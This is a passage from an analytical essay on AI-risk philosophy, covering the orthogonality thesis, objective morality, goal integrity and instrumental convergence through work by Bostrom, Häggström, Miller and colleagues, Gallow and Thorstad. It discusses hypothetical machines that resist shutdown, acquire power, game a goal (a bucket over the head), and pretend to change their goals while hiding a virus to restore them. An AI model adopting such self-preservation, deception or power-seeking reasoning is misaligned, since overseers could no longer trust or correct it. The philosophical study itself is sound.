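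In an earlier post, *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), Bentham's Bulldog responds to Bostrom's suggestion of an overriding desire. People have overcome some of their evolved instincts through reflection, so a machine with a strong desire for paperclips might do the same, especially once it had experienced pleasure and realised it was good. The comparison is imperfect because people who resist one instinct can usually draw on other things they care about, whereas the paperclip machine has no other final goal. Bentham's Bulldog gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50 per cent, and still puts the chance of AI ending humanity at about 8 per cent.

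### Why a moral machine might still be deadly

Even if the Tall Order is true, people are safe only if objective morality favours their survival. Bostrom considers the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism is correct, meaning that the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligence that obeyed this morality would convert all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would probably die.

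Bostrom proposes a compromise in which the machine devotes almost the whole accessible universe to pleasure but leaves the Milky Way for humans and other animals. About a hundred billion galaxies would still be converted, and he considers this choice consistent with "placing great weight on morality". Häggström disagreed in a 2014 post, arguing that only the Milky Way matters to the decision because the other galaxies have the same fate either way. Sparing it might mean choosing 10^24 thriving beings over 10^45 even happier ones, which by utilitarian standards would be far worse than every immoral act in history. Häggström shared Bostrom's preference for the preserve but could not see how to justify it morally. The compromise is available only if people can choose the machine's values. If the Tall Order is true, the machine will follow objective morality whatever they choose.

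Häggström also considers a bleaker case, in which every sentient being experiences more suffering than pleasure over its life and evolution has misled people about their own happiness. The highest possible total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, and a utilitarian machine would reach it by exterminating all sentient life.

Müller and Cannon think that if extinction were the ethically best outcome, it would be misleading to call it a "risk". Bentham's Bulldog similarly says that people should not try to avoid being killed by a machine if the killing is objectively good. But someone who wants to know whether humanity will survive still needs to take these cases into account.

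### How doubt about the Tall Order affects the risk

Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but thinks it prudent to give it a probability above zero and below one. The chance that it is true then lowers the risk from superintelligence without removing it. Let p be the probability that the Tall Order is true, q the risk of human extinction if it is false, and r the risk if it is true. The overall risk is

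risk = (1 − p)q + pr.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 30 per cent, q is 20 per cent and r is 5 per cent. The risk is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.155, or 15.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for someone who dismisses the Tall Order completely. If a moral machine would never cause extinction, r is zero and the risk falls to 14 per cent. Even someone who was 90 per cent confident in the Tall Order and set r at zero would put the risk at 2 per cent.

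Under this formula, the Tall Order lowers the risk only if r is smaller than q, a condition Häggström does not state. If there were a 50 per cent chance that objective morality required something like hedonium, the risk in the first example would be 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29, or 29 per cent. In that case, the possibility that machines will be moral would make extinction more likely.

Häggström says explicitly that the risk he means is more than negligible. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at about 10 per cent. He acknowledges that it is unclear how to assign a probability to a metaethical claim, since standard decision theory deals mainly with empirical claims.

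### Many end points, a few or one

Armstrong suggested to Häggström picturing a machine's final goal as a point that may move through the space of all possible goals as the machine revises it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal could come to rest at most of the points in this space. If the Tall Order is right, every path leads to the single goal that objective morality prescribes, or perhaps to a small group of goals if morality allows ties. A third possibility is that the goal never settles.

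Between these extremes, there may be a limited number of end points, each attracting the goals that start near it. Designers could not then give a superintelligence any goal they liked, but they would still have some choice. They would have to find out which end points were good for people and give the machine a first goal that led to one of them.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested that greater intelligence might change some moral outlooks but not others. Someone who values all people equally but eats meat might find on reflection that these attitudes conflict, and give up one of them. But an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist might both become far more intelligent without changing sides, because their loyalties come from history rather than logic.

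## Do agents keep their final goals?

According to the argument for goal integrity, a superintelligence will usually protect its final goal, because most replacements look worse when judged by its current goal. Häggström's fourth and last challenge concerns what he calls "the messy case of human motivations". Humans are the most intelligent agents anyone has observed, but many cannot say what their final goals are, and the rest often change their minds.

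An instrumental goal can also become a final one. Someone may take up teaching for the salary, come to love it, and carry on unpaid after retiring, perhaps without ever deciding to make teaching a final goal. If this happens often, we can predict little about what an agent will want in twenty years from its final goals today. The example also counts against goal integrity, since the teacher did nothing to prevent the change.

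Two reviews of *Here Be Dragons* raised this objection before Häggström's paper did. Bergström (2016) found it very doubtful that ordinary intelligent people have final goals, and thought that any they do have are hardly constant. Häggström responded to a version of this review on his blog on 13 April 2016. In June, Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom*, a hostile blog review, added that there is no clear line between final and instrumental goals. People who ask themselves why they have their final goal may cite another goal, which makes the first one instrumental. Some goals can also be both.

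The distinction between final and instrumental goals can survive this objection. A person can sail both for its own sake and to keep fit, and would go on sailing even if it no longer kept them fit. But the review also raises the question of why a machine could not question its final goal if people can. Its example is a machine that guards nuclear missiles, realises they are a terrible idea, and fires them all into space. To reach that judgement, the machine needs some standard other than its goal of guarding the missiles. People usually have several standards. They can judge their careers by what they want for their families, and their families' demands by what they want from their careers. Human changes of mind may therefore show how agents with many goals behave, whereas the agents in the theory's standard examples have only one.

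### People who do not want to improve themselves

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh had used human examples to test the theory before either review, in *AI prediction case study 5*, written for the proceedings of a 2012 conference. They accept that an AI of almost any design could develop Omohundro's drives, but question whether it very likely would. They argue that if an AI could have any motivation that a human has, humans should have the drives too, and many don't. Some people turn down powerful careers, some damage their minds for the sake of other pleasures, and the Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit make people fitter to serve Satan. Omohundro cites people who want to improve themselves as evidence for his thesis, so people who don't should count as evidence against it.

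A commenter objected that someone who gives up some rationality for pleasure is trading an instrumental good for a final one, which is what instrumental goods are for. Spending money on a holiday in Tahiti doesn't show that the traveller had no use for money. The commenter also pointed out that humans have short lives and learn with difficulty, whereas an AI might not. This is a good defence of the thesis, but it also limits what the thesis predicts. An agent will improve itself only when it values the improvement more than what it gives up, and that depends on its goals.

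In his 2021 article, Häggström himself replies to the human case by arguing that people change their goals because they do not know what they want. They try out one aim after another until one resonates, which makes them easy for other people and their culture to influence. A paperclip maximiser does not have this problem because it knows its goal. The nearest human equivalent he can think of is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

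This reply shows that flexible goals need not be a sign of intelligence, but it gives little evidence that they are a sign of confusion. If people were only discovering what they had wanted all along, those who knew themselves better should change their goals less, and Häggström does not show that they do. The teacher was not confused about wanting a salary, and insisting that the love of teaching was there from the start would again make the theory impossible to test. The addict is a doubtful example too, since many addicts want to be rid of the craving.

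Häggström also observes that humans seem more inclined than less intelligent animals to step back and reconsider their lives. "Extrapolating wildly", he speculates that a superintelligence might do so even more. He leaves the question open and suggests that the answer may depend on the machine's design. His reply also depends on the design, because a programmer could write an explicit goal into code that the machine could read, but a machine that picked up its goals during training might understand them no better than people understand theirs.

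### Would a messy machine tidy itself up?

Omohundro expects that even a machine with confused goals would replace them with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. He bases this on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that others can exploit any agent that does not maximise expected utility. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money.

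Armstrong and colleagues doubt that this pressure is always strong enough. Humans buy extended warranties they don't need, but they rarely repeat the mistake until they are ruined, and a machine that lost only small amounts might not care either. Tidying up is also risky, because a utility maximiser will sacrifice anything its function omits for the smallest gain in something it includes. A machine that did not fully understand its own values could lose some of them for good by writing them down too early, so it might decide not to tidy up. Competition would make tidying up more attractive, because rivals would look for weaknesses to exploit.

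Confused goals may thus last longer than Omohundro supposed, and while they last, the agent has no definite goal to which the argument for goal integrity could apply.

### Changing a goal in order to serve it

A machine with a perfectly clear goal may also have reason to change it. Omohundro noticed that an agent could benefit from adding a desire for revenge to its goals, provided its enemies knew about it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. Whether the machine changes its goal depends on which other agents are around, so their examples count against strong orthogonality, which has to hold in every environment, but not against the weak version, which has to hold in only one. They describe three conditions that usually have to be met. The machine must expect to do better by the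 standard of its old goal if it adopts the new one. It must care how other agents will treat it. Those agents must also be able to observe its goal at least partly, since otherwise they would have no reason to treat it differently.

A simple game shows how this works. Alice can be nice or mean to the machine, and the machine promises to reward her if she is nice. The paper gives no numbers, so suppose that the machine gains 10 paperclips if Alice is nice and none if she is mean. Being nice costs her 2 dollars. The reward is worth 5 dollars to her, and the machine gives up 3 paperclips to provide it. Once Alice has been nice, the machine will have 7 paperclips if it keeps its promise and 10 if it doesn't, so a pure paperclip maximiser will break it. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the machine gets no paperclips.

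Now suppose that the machine first rewrites its goal in front of Alice so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 5 paperclips. After Alice has been nice, keeping the promise is worth 7 to the machine and breaking it only 5, so the machine will pay. Alice is nice because she can expect to gain 3 dollars overall. The machine ends up with 7 paperclips instead of none, so the change is the better choice by the standard of its old goal.

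Threats can work the same way. If the machine visibly made itself want to punish meanness, and the punishment would cost Alice more than 2 dollars, she would be nice without any reward and the machine would keep all 10 paperclips. In this example, the machine therefore keeps the most paperclips by changing its goal to a more vindictive one.

Miller and colleagues argue that a machine can sometimes produce more paperclips by changing its goal. Adopting a new behaviour while keeping the old goal would not be enough, because other agents respond to the change of goal itself. The machine compares the goals exactly as the argument for goal integrity says it will, but in this case it finds that keeping the old goal would produce fewer paperclips. Miller and colleagues prefer to call this an exception to strong orthogonality rather than to goal integrity, because a more intelligent machine would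 see more opportunities of this kind and so end up with different goals.

### A mountain of paperclips

Häggström tells a more dramatic version in his 2021 book *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking Machines"), which his article from the same year quotes. A more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximiser. The captor can read its prisoner's source code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the prisoner refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the prisoner obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maximiser works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it replaces its goal with that of preserving ecosystems.

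This outcome depends on how the machine makes decisions. Häggström notes that it follows from both classical approaches, causal and evidential decision theory, but apparently not from functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach designed partly to help agents resist blackmail. If everyone knows that an agent will never yield to such threats, nobody gains by making them. Outside special cases like this, Häggström expects a superintelligence to revise its final goal rarely or never, even if it sometimes reflects on it.

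A series of goal changes can be disastrous even if each change is reasonable. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goal to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal, and they agree because peace will bring so many extra thumbtacks. The former paperclip maximiser has voluntarily come to hate paperclips. It could have prevented this by including a clause in its first change that forbade any later change that was bad for its original goal.

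How much a machine changes its final goal depends on its environment. A machine that is much more powerful than everyone else does not need to please anyone and will probably keep its goal. If it faces a few agents that could help or harm it, it will probably make some changes. In the extreme case, many equally advanced machines compete for scarce resources, the slightest disadvantage is fatal, and they fail to agree on limits. Each then gains by devoting a little more of its goal to influencing the others, until the goal contains almost nothing else. Miller and colleagues think the survivors might converge on nearly the same final goal, but they stress that this is only a possibility.

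A reader of Häggström's blog pointed out that people also care how others treat them, reveal some of their goals, and live in a competitive world. This suggests another explanation for why people come to value means as ends. Someone who is loyal only when it serves their interests makes a poor ally, so people may benefit from coming to value loyalty for its own sake. The change would then be useful to them rather than a symptom of confusion.

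In the abstract of the 2020 paper, Miller and colleagues write that "nothing in our analysis weakens arguments concerning the risks of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The abstract of their January 2020 preprint doesn't include this sentence. They have good reasons for the claim. A machine that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would have no need to compromise, and any weaker machine would do better by pretending to change its goal than by changing it. It might even hide a virus that later restored its old goal.

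The sentence may still be slightly too strong. The paper opens with a story in which programmers threaten to switch off a paperclip maximiser while it is weak. The machine protects itself by giving real weight to human welfare, and after it becomes superintelligent it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips. If people could reliably check a machine's goals while it was still weak, they might be safer than the simple version of the theory implies.

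### What an agent with random desires would do

Goal integrity is one item on Bostrom's list of convergent goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the whole list in *Instrumental Convergence* (2023), a draft that became *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their goals, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to acquire resources.

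Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are unknown. Each desire is a number that measures how much Sia likes one complete way the world could go, and Gallow draws these numbers at random without favouring any world. Given any two plans with different expected results, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But three biases appear when Sia has more choices:

- **Less chance.** The value of a plan with many possible results is an average of many random numbers, so it tends to be middling. A plan with a certain result is more often the best available, and also more often the worst.
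- **Unchanged desires.** Suppose that Sia can keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them and be sure to choose B. Keeping them leaves two possible outcomes and changing them leaves one. If Sia's liking for each of the three is an independent draw from the same distribution, the best of them involves keeping its desires two times out of three.
- **More options.** If Sia can take the first of ten prizes or wait for the other nine, the prize it likes best is probably among the nine, so it will probably wait.

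Gallow finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. A choice that leaves more options open can also be more dangerous. For example, Gallow's hypothetical agent, Sia, might have to choose between surviving but ending the game and playing a round of Russian roulette before facing the same choice again. Sia will probably play the round, because most of the possible plans begin that way.

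A commenter on the draft made a strong objection. Any two tickets in a lottery are equally likely to win, but if 99 of the 100 tickets are red, the winner is probably red. Similarly, any two complete plans may be equally likely to suit Sia while most of the best plans begin by improving technology. The commenter described a world in which Sia makes a million small changes and can first acquire a tool that makes every later change ten times larger. For most goals, getting the tool first seems sensible. Gallow had replied to an earlier version that Sia's biases favor opposite choices in such a case, and that it was hard to say which was stronger. The commenter then changed the example so that Sia has the same number of available actions with or without the tool, so that neither bias would apply.

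Much of the disagreement is about which desires to count. Sia has random desires about its own actions as well as their results, so it is as likely to dislike gathering resources as to enjoy it, whereas a paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that nobody can predict Sia's desires, but considers it a fair objection that training a machine for a task would make some desires more likely than others. People will presumably train machines to achieve results, and resources help achieve many results.

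Other philosophers deny even the bias towards unchanged desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to it, since it no longer has the goal. A defender of the theory can answer that the agent still has the goal when it decides whether to give it up. If the agent can see then that giving up the goal will mean fewer paperclips, it has a reason to keep the goal.

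### Wanting power and wanting enough to be dangerous

One can accept that most agents want resources and still doubt that they want them badly enough to cause a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues had already pointed out that Omohundro's argument tacitly assumes they do, and this assumption is the main target of Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that things such as power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents are likely to pursue those things, and that many are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The case for catastrophe needs the third claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the first two. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

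One defence of the strong claim is that developers will give machines the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees that this happens on a small scale. For example, one program had to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. But a machine that liked people to drink slightly too much green tea would also have the wrong goal, and it would be very unlikely to conquer the world. He doubts that more capable systems will make extreme mistakes. When he told the language model GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

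Another defence is a proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) that, in a certain class of models, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. Being switched off is a single state with no way out, so if the highest reward is equally likely to belong to any state, it will usually belong to some other one. Thorstad replies by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states in which the machine does nothing except count sheep. By the same reasoning, most machines would now choose to go there and never leave. If so, the danger is easy to remove. But if the machine would notice that all the dreams are much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

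Thorstad also doubts that the possible rewards are equally likely. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two acts describes a possible robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Having the further options of blackmailing or murdering her would not make that more likely.

These are strong objections to counting possible goals, but the paperclip argument does not rely on counting, because it is about what would serve one particular goal. The bank example also supports the other side, because Thorstad's other values stop him from robbing the bank. A machine that lacked those values, or held them weakly, would only have to weigh the drawbacks and the chance of failure. The main question is therefore whether training reliably produces such values, and GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about that. The model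 was answering a hypothetical question, and an agent that understood morality without caring about it could have given the same reply.

Thorstad's strong claim also requires that catastrophic ambitions be likely in a wide range of agents. It is fair to demand this of Bostrom, who thinks the two theses suggest the outlines of an argument that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of superintelligence. Häggström does not need to show this much, because he uses the theory to predict only what might plausibly happen, and a single sufficiently powerful machine with the wrong goal could be enough to cause a catastrophe.
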